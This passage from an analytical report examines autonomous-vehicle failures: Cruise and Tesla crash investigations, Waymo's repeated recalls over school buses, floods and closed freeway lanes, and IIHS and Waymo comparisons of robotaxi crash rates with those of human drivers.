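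Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, but it was unusual for the front section to be hidden while the rear section moved differently from what the software predicted. This failure meets the earlier definition of brittleness. A human driver behind the bus would not need to work out where its front was before braking for its rear.

In the second crash, on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She was seriously injured but survived.

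Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent identified three errors, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own location wrong. Together these errors led the car to keep moving when it should have made an emergency stop. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better.

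Pulling out of traffic is often sensible after a minor collision, but not with a person under the car. When NHTSA closed its own investigation, it noted that Cruise had told it the fault could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in front of the car. The car failed to recognize the kind of collision and applied a response meant for a different one. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 copies of the collision-detection software, all with the defect.

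Cruise estimated that without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur at most once in every 10 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30 million miles without such a collision. Cruise made its estimate after a single event, so it must rest largely on assumptions about how often people end up on the ground in front of a car. If the estimate was right, ordinary test driving would have been unlikely to reveal the problem in advance.

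The scandal that followed was mostly about Cruise's conduct towards regulators, which does not explain why the car moved. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that part of the stated reason was its failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the woman. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Luu, who published detailed notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's review of Cruise's conduct, suspects that the journalists who wrote four of five news stories about the review had not read it.

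### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when necessary. The engineering standard grades this as Level 2, so despite its name, FSD is not an automated driving system in the sense used here. Tesla also has a driverless car, the Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026. It has no steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

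A driverless car has to handle its own errors. When a driver supervises the software, a crash usually means that the software made a mistake and the driver did not correct it in time. Drivers correct many other mistakes that never appear in crash records, so a low number of crashes does not mean that the software rarely fails. A warning that comes too late is itself a safety defect, because the design relies on the driver being able to respond.

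NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a post in which Tesla said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario "no matter how rare". That is about 200 million miles a day, but it includes miles driven with FSD switched off.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns common driving conditions. It began in October 2024 after Tesla reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Fortune (2024). By March 2026 investigators had identified nine crashes and moved the case to a more advanced stage called an engineering analysis. This stage covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to NHTSA.

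NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the findings so far. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added software meant to detect when the cameras could not see well and warn the driver. In the crashes investigators reviewed, this software either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's records revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

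Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and started work on an update the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It has also announced a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the effects of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it.

Tesla's training data almost certainly contain fog and low sun, so calling these conditions out of distribution would be too simple. FSD had to detect the vehicle ahead and also recognise when its cameras could no longer do so reliably. More training may not help much in detecting a vehicle completely hidden by glare, but it could help FSD recognise that its cameras are unreliable, since the glare itself is visible.

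In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for the size of the data sets used to train and test the warning software, and the number of examples in them that showed fog, glare or dust. It also asked for material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for the reasons behind a 2024 update that changed a warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. None of these requests is a finding of fault.

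In August NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of its requests, including those about individual crashes and the radar document, but the questions about training data were still due on 12 August. If investigators find a defect and Tesla does not issue a recall, a panel will consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. In a separate investigation, NHTSA is examining whether FSD breaks traffic laws, including how it responds to signals, signs and lane markings (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

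More deaths have been reported since then. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three further fatal crashes with FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler assistance system, engaged. Because of redactions in the federal crash records, the public cannot tell whether poor visibility, or anything else outside the software's training, contributed.

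### Mechanisms without rates

The Tempe investigation found that the software discarded a woman's past positions each time it relabelled her, which a crash rate could not have shown. But investigators chose these cases because they went badly, so the findings do not show how often the same software handled similar situations well.

A death rate calculated from the Tempe test route is biased upward, because it counts only the route where somebody died and leaves out all of Uber's other driving. The route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles. One death in that distance is more than 160 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The mileage data for Tesla is also incomplete, and NHTSA has had to ask the company how many miles its cars drive each month with FSD engaged.

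The crash count may also be incomplete. NHTSA believes that limitations in how Tesla labelled its data could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it, so the worst crashes may be the most likely to go unreported. Comparing these systems with human drivers requires statistics for whole fleets rather than investigations of individual crashes.

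### Engineering and management as a rival explanation

These cases might also be failures of engineering and management that reveal little about machine learning. Uber is the clearest example, since its engineers wrote the rules that discarded an object's past positions and delayed braking, and its managers took the second operator out of the car. The NTSB found that the company had no safety division and rarely checked the videos of its operators at work.

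After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked without the delay. It then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, six months after the crash. In the simulation, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

The simulation is weaker support than it looks, because Uber's engineers already knew what had happened in the crash. The new software's success does not show how it would handle situations the engineers had not anticipated. The new version also labelled the woman correctly, which the old one never did. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from better rules and how much from better recognition.

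Some of the bad engineering was a response to unreliable recognition. Uber delayed braking because it feared its software would detect hazards that were not there. It reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Tesla may have faced a similar trade-off, since NHTSA has asked what the company changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility and whether those changes made real hazards easier to miss.

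Cruise's record also suggests that fixing known problems is not enough to prevent new ones. Cruise fixed the bus problem in two days, but six months later its software failed in an unrelated situation. Waymo's flood recall shows that such failures also happen at well-run companies.

The two explanations are compatible. The software made the first mistake because it met a situation it could not handle, and nothing else prevented the injury because of failures in engineering and management. The second explanation matters more for Uber, because an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Cruise had no operator in the car, so more depended on the software recognising that something was wrong.

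The training data that NHTSA has requested could help explain why Tesla's software failed to warn drivers. If the software was trained on few examples of fog, glare and dust, that shortage is a plausible cause. If it was trained on many, the choice of sensors or the threshold for issuing a warning is a more likely cause.

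## Repeated failures in Waymo's recall filings, 2024 to 2026

Waymo's recalls make it possible to follow one company's software after it is repaired, which crash investigations seldom do. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send NHTSA a report on the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. Waymo filed at least eight of these reports between February 2024 and November 2026. It owns all its cars and updates their software itself, so it had often finished a repair before it filed. In two cases, one involving stopped school buses and the other closed freeway lanes, its cars made similar mistakes again after every affected car had received the repair.

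### A towed pickup, a utility pole and some gates

On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix came up behind a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the Waymo car's lane. The software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and the car hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

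Waymo called such an encounter "exceptionally rare", which is plausible. But all its cars run much the same software, so if one car fails in a scene, the next to arrive will probably fail too. Two human drivers would be less likely to make the same mistake minutes apart. Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and filed the recall two months later, after discussing the matter with NHTSA on five dates.

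The next recall followed a collision on 21 May 2024, when a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley drove slowly into a wooden utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision. The pole had to stand within the road, with no hard edge on the map between it and the driving surface. The perception software had to give it a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. The pole had to be in the car's intended path, with nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. The last condition may explain why testing had not exposed the fault. If most poles stand next to something else that the car avoids, the car can steer clear of them without responding to the poles themselves, much as a network can classify a bird by its background. Waymo changed both the software and the map.

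Waymo took longer to address collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions since December 2022. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists nine more, the last on 11 December 2024, and states that none of the collisions caused an injury. Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness and improved the software in stages. The final version reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024. Waymo wrote that it had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

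None of the five later recalls concerned towed vehicles, poles or gates, so these repairs may have worked. The evidence is weak for the towed pickup repair, because the fleet may never have encountered another truck towed that way.

### School buses

Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up what it calls priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how this design led the cars to break the law. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After this change, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

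The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and found the fault. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going round a bus as children got off. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that other incidents were likely. Waymo later counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November.

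These cars had encountered school buses before. Waymo says the feature that avoids blocking priority vehicles existed before August, and that the behaviour appeared only when another part of the software began sending that feature different predictions. Waymo therefore could not have found the fault in the miles its cars drove before the August release.

Waymo installed the repair on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed, and its lawyer sent Waymo a letter listing 19 incidents since the start of the school year. In one of them, according to The Robot Report, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district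 asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off students. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked whether the company would stop driving at those times and whether it had fixed the software. Waymo did not suspend the service.

Five of the 19 incidents happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software updates. Waymo spent nearly two weeks of that month installing the repair, and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet, so these incidents are poor evidence that it failed.

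The incident of 12 January 2026 is clearer because every affected car had the repair by then. The NTSB found that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, in daylight and on a dry road. It stayed there while other drivers went past, and moved only after the remote agent wrongly answered that the bus's signals were not active. This was a different fault from the one Waymo had repaired. The car apparently could not interpret the scene reliably and depended on the agent to settle the question. The result was the same as in the autumn, but a change to how the software ranks its objectives could not have prevented it. The district reported another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

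On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. A recall query is an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

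Knowing that "most" of the incidents came after the repair isn't enough to tell whether they became more or less frequent, because the two periods differ in length. The fault was widespread for about two months before the repair, and roughly eight months of school followed before the query opened. Suppose there were 100 incidents over those ten months. If 60 came after the repair, the rate fell from 20 a month to 7.5. If 90 did, it rose from 5 a month to about 11. The fleet was also growing, so even a steady monthly count would mean fewer incidents per mile. The statement does establish that the repair did not end the incidents. Some of them may have had nothing to do with the August release, since Waymo's engineers were looking into an increase, which implies that cars had sometimes passed stopped buses before.

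### Flooded roads

Waymo filed the recall for the April 2026 flood with NHTSA on 6 May. It covered 3,791 vehicles running the fifth or sixth generation of its driving system. Waymo wrote that it was still developing the final remedy. In its reply, NHTSA listed the remedy as "not supplied" and told Waymo to amend the report to describe one.

The interim measure, keeping cars away from fast roads that might flood, is sensible and may well prevent another such accident. But while the cars avoid floods, their driving can't show whether the software has become better at stopping for them. The measure also depends on forecasts and maps to identify dangerous roads in time, so a car could still encounter deep water from a burst water main on a dry day.

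### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told reporters that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a lane merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it had found and dealt with the causes.

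The April measures may not have been relevant to the May events. A list of planned closures helps a car that would otherwise miss a sign at a ramp, but it helps less when a car already on the freeway treats a gap between two cones as an open path.

The June repair was broader. Waymo changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slow down whenever the car detected that it might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones and allowed more use of remote assistance there. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

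Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers' account of the second recall. Three more events followed on 9 November. These probably involved the three cars that entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, although Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that incident to 5 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 events.

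In the same week, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars slow traffic in all the lanes behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. Its spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, said the driverless cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. He stressed that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem effectively.

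The order applies only to California, but Waymo then took its cars off freeways everywhere. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company told Newsweek it wanted to "evaluate our performance". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) says this was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year. On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers its whole driverless fleet. As with the floods, the remedy for now is to keep the cars away from the situation.

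Counting cars overstates how much information this record contains. The 13 events in the spring fell on only three dates, and several cars probably met the same closure each time. As with the towed pickup, seven cars making the same mistake at the same cones are closer to one failure than to seven. Comparing 13 events in the spring with 11 in the autumn therefore doesn't show whether the June repair helped.

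However, growth cannot explain much of the recurrence. The first freeway recall covered 3,871 vehicles, so the number of cars able to use freeways rose by at most 16% between the two recalls, although each car may have driven more freeway miles. The repair was also meant to handle lane closures in general. Cones and closed lanes are common on American freeways, and most drivers learn to stay out of a closed lane however workers arrange the cones.

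### Hand signals and dark traffic lights

The other recall of 19 November followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal reports that the car obeyed the officer, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped, so the car apparently treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo had completed an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

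Uber's software in Tempe also lost information it already had when it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it relabelled her. Cruise's car hit a bus whose front section had moved out of view. In all three cases the software needed to keep track of something its sensors were not currently reporting, and recognising more kinds of objects would not have enabled it to do that.

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, so many Waymo cars asked for remote assistance that their requests overwhelmed the service. Drivers in California must treat a junction with dark traffic lights as an all-way stop. One dark light is not a hard problem, but the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do. Staffing that is adequate on an average day may fall short in a blackout because a single event prompts many requests at once. The slow answers were a different failure from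 the one on 12 January, when a car quickly got a wrong answer. The June freeway repair may add to the remote staff's work.

### Recognition failures and priority failures

The table sorts the recalls by whether the car failed to recognise the hazard or gave priority to another aim. The vehicle counts show how many vehicles each recall covered.

| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
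| February 2024 | Towed pickup | 444 | Recognition, in a broad sense |
| June 2024 | Utility pole | 672 | Recognition |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 1,212 | Either or both |
| December 2025 | School buses | 3,067 | Priority |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | Probably priority |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction | 3,871 | Recognition in Phoenix, either or both in the Bay Area |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Unclear |
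| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | Probably recognition |

The school bus recall is the clearest case of a priority failure. The cars recognised the bus well enough to stop or slow down for it, but the software ranked moving out of the way above waiting. The cars were also wrong about being in the way, which was a kind of misperception, but that mistake mattered only because of the ranking. Waymo wrote that the repaired software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying still for the bus.

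In the flood, the car detected water that was "potentially untraversable" and slowed but did not stop. This failure is harder to classify because Waymo named no competing aim. The car's software may have rated stopping on a 40 mph road as the greater danger, which would be a priority failure. Or it may have underestimated the water's depth, which would be closer to a recognition failure.

In its freeway recall, Waymo said its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the signs. For the Bay Area, it blamed "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards," a failure to notice the construction zone, or both. It did not name the other hazards. The software may have steered cars into closed lanes to keep them away from other traffic, since those lanes are usually empty. For gates and chains, Waymo likewise blamed either how the software had detected the barrier or how it had responded.

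The towed pickup fits the scheme least well. The software may have detected the pickup correctly but predicted that it would follow the tow truck in the ordinary way. That would be a recognition failure only if recognition includes predicting how an object will move.

More training pictures of cones at night could help a car that does not notice them, but not one that notices them and drives through anyway. Changing a car's priorities can also create problems in other situations. A car that always waits for a school bus may block an ambulance behind it, and one that brakes for every possible construction zone may cause a rear-end crash on a fast road. Engineers can look for such side effects in simulation, but only in situations they think to include.

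Failures in ranking aims can involve generalisation, as recognition failures can. A system that learns most of its behaviour may also learn how to rank its aims, and that ranking can be wrong for combinations that were rare in training. It is unclear from the recall reports whether training or a programmer set the rankings that failed. If a programmer wrote the rule about not blocking buses, the school bus fault is more like Uber's delayed braking than like a network misled by a shortcut.

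### Whether the repairs held

Waymo's recalls covered ten times as many vehicles in November 2026 as in February 2024, so recalls would probably have become more frequent even if the software had not changed. A situation that arises once in 100 million miles comes up about once a year when the fleet drives two million miles a week, and about every five weeks at ten times that mileage. As the fleet grows, its cars also drive in new places. The number of recalls can therefore rise while the failure rate per mile falls, and Waymo's average safety record is good.

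Averages over all miles do not show whether a particular repair worked, because stopped school buses and lane closures make up a tiny share of those miles. A better measure would be the number of failures per stopped bus or per closure, before and after the update. If cars encountered about 3,000 stopped buses in a row without a failure, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo can probably count these encounters from its own logs, but its recall reports do not include the numbers.

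Waymo also writes the reports itself. Each has a field for the cause of the defect, and in the six reports from February 2024 to July 2026 Waymo either left it blank or wrote "not reported". The explanations come from other fields, such as the description of the defect and the chronology. A phrase like "and/or" covers two different faults, so an outsider cannot tell which one returned in October. Waymo also decides how to word the defect, and a narrow wording makes a later failure look like a new problem instead of a failed repair. It filed one recall because its cars entered freeway construction zones in April and May, and a separate one because they entered closed freeway lanes in October and November.

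Waymo does report events that reflect badly on it. One of its cars hit and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and Waymo told NHTSA the same day. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the collision and have not linked it to the school bus fault.

The school bus failures are unusual because people outside Waymo had their own cameras. Austin's school buses film vehicles that pass their stop arms, and the district documented 19 violations. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations, but not every violation leads to a citation. Without the bus cameras, the public record would consist largely of what Waymo chose to count. Closed freeway lanes have no such cameras, so Waymo's cars may have entered other closed lanes without anyone outside the company noticing.

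Human drivers make some of these mistakes too. Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, and on 12 January five other vehicles passed the same bus. But a person who passes a bus has often either chosen to break the law or not been paying attention. One driver's mistake does not spread to every other driver in the city, and police can deal with drivers one at a time. A faulty software release reaches thousands of cars within weeks. A good repair does too, so it matters a lot whether the repair covers every situation in which the fault can arise.

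The freeway episode is the best reason to think that Waymo's repairs have sometimes been too narrow. The company responded to missed signs in April and to cones in May by restricting driving twice and updating the whole fleet's software, but cars were in closed lanes again by October. Waymo attributes the later events to "unusual circumstances", according to Claims Journal. If that is accurate, the June software handled the closures Waymo had in mind but not less usual ones, which would be a failure of generalisation. If the autumn closures looked much like those in May, the repair did not work. Detailed descriptions of the 11 events could help show which explanation is right.

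## Crash rates across whole fleets

Waymo's recall reports show that its cars repeat some mistakes, but not how often they crash compared with human drivers. That comparison requires crash counts and miles driven for both the cars and people driving on similar roads. The hardest part is counting crashes the same way for both.

### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published an independent comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started from the crash reports that NHTSA requires from companies running automated vehicles. Until June 2025 those companies had to report almost any contact, and one company reported a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers report much less, and more than half of US crashes in 2019 were never reported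 to the police.

The researchers took 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped those that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without an actual crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, disregarding damage to the car's expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

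Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo crashes instead of 64, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the other 308 crashes. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the crashes they had excluded and found them in 16%. Adding back 16% of the 308 would still leave Waymo's rate about 44% below the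 human rate.

The gap varied a lot by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure is unreliable because it comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate there could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, compared with a human rate of 3.5.

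Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that San Francisco's small gap may be partly due to record-keeping. Waymo (2025) notes that California police data systematically omit crashes that only damage property, which makes human drivers there look better. The IIHS data support this explanation. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was about 75% to 81% lower in each of the three larger cities, although San Francisco's figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

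### Waymo's own figures

By June 2026, Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. These figures count every crash in which a moving or waiting Waymo car made contact with another road user or object, whoever was at fault.

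Waymo builds the human benchmark from police records and mileage in the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is a crash for each of them. It assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes.

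| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

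The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's figure for human drivers in San Francisco is about five times the 1.27 per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes, and they included Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's benchmark is probably the better match for its cars' routes, but its current rate of 0.67 is still about 47% below the Teoh figure.

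### Objections to the comparison

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, cited Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, who pointed out that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with nobody inside. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found a similar share in the state's latest data. An empty car has no passengers to injure, so its injury rate is lower even if it drives no better. In the IIHS sample, 81% of the crashes involving empty Waymo cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied ones.

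This effect is real but can't explain most of the gap. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's advantage is as large for airbag crashes as for injuries. The 68% figure also includes crashes that hurt nobody.

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, objected that Waymo's cars mostly use streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's weighting partly addresses this by comparing the cars with people driving in the same neighbourhoods, though not necessarily on the same streets or at the same hours. The objection applies more strongly to the IIHS comparison. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in that study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the researchers couldn't correct for the difference because they had no data on mileage by speed limit.

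Liu also said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lack the raw data. The IIHS study, published six months later, partly addresses this objection because its authors classified the crashes themselves. They still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage figures, and no federal rule requires companies to publish these.

Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that safety figures mean little without information about the people who help the cars remotely. Waymo replied that an outside auditor had found its remote assistance in line with industry standards, but that finding does not show how many crashes the remote staff prevent. The crash rates therefore measure the software and its human helpers together, and the software alone might do worse.

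The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it and still be less safe than a careful person. Comparing cars with careful drivers is hard because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re came closer to that comparison by setting insurance claims from 25 million Waymo miles against those of people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The comparison leaves out older cars, but it still includes drunk drivers.

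Koopman's objection about software is the most relevant to generalisation. An update can add a new fault, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses, so he wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that it tests each release and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. For injuries, the fleet now drives enough to show a clear difference within a month of an update. At four million miles a week, a month's driving would produce about 65 injury crashes at the human rate and about 12 at Waymo's. For serious injuries, a month with none would barely show an improvement, and for deaths a month is far too short.

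### Fatal crashes

Zipper reported in January 2026 that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided miles by deaths and concluded that Waymo's rate of one death per 64 million miles was worse than the US average of about one per 80 million.

But the national figure counts deaths, while Waymo's counts every fatal crash that one of its cars was in. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national total rises by one, but both drivers have been in a fatal crash. The IIHS data are a better comparison because they count each driver involved in a fatal crash. They contain 4,895 such cases over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. By that measure Waymo's record looks better than the human one, though two events are too few to settle the comparison.

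Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, but its percentages imply that its cars had been in three crashes with a serious injury or death by June 2026, so at most three were fatal. If none were fatal, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit for 271.3 million miles at 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. With two fatal crashes, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3 and the limit rises to 2.3. With three, it becomes 7.8 and the limit rises to 2.9. Two or three fatal crashes would make Waymo's actual rate between a third and a half of the human rate, which is 2.2 in the IIHS data. But both upper limits are above the human rate, so the record falls just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

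If Waymo's cars caused none of the crashes, counting only crashes they caused would bring the limit back down to 1.1. The human benchmark would then also have to leave out drivers who did not cause their crashes, so it would fall too.

In an early post, *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called the company's statements that it was already saving lives "hype". In a calculation much like Kalra and Paddock's, he found that Waymo would need 300 million miles without a death, even if no software update ever added a defect. He has since said that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agrees that there are not yet enough miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

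The large drop in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, but deaths may not fall at the same rate. Apparently two of Waymo's three severe crashes were fatal, whereas about one in ten would be expected from the human benchmarks. With only three crashes, this difference could easily be chance. Liu suggests that if it is real, it may be because robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts.

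### Roads and weather that the statistics leave out

Crash statistics cover a narrower range of driving conditions than the cars now operate in. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because Waymo's cars did not use them without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. Freeways accounted for about 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the study areas.

Waymo's benchmark still covers only surface streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison, but it does not say whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. If they do, Waymo's rates probably look a little too good, because freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

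The comparison therefore excludes two of the worst failures of 2026. The cars that entered closed lanes were on freeways, and the flood that carried a car into a creek was in San Antonio, which is not one of the five areas. The comparison also includes little or no driving in snow, because none of those areas gets much of it. An 82% reduction in injuries on the streets of Phoenix and Los Angeles is not evidence of how the cars would handle a freeway work zone or an icy hill.

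### What new cities show

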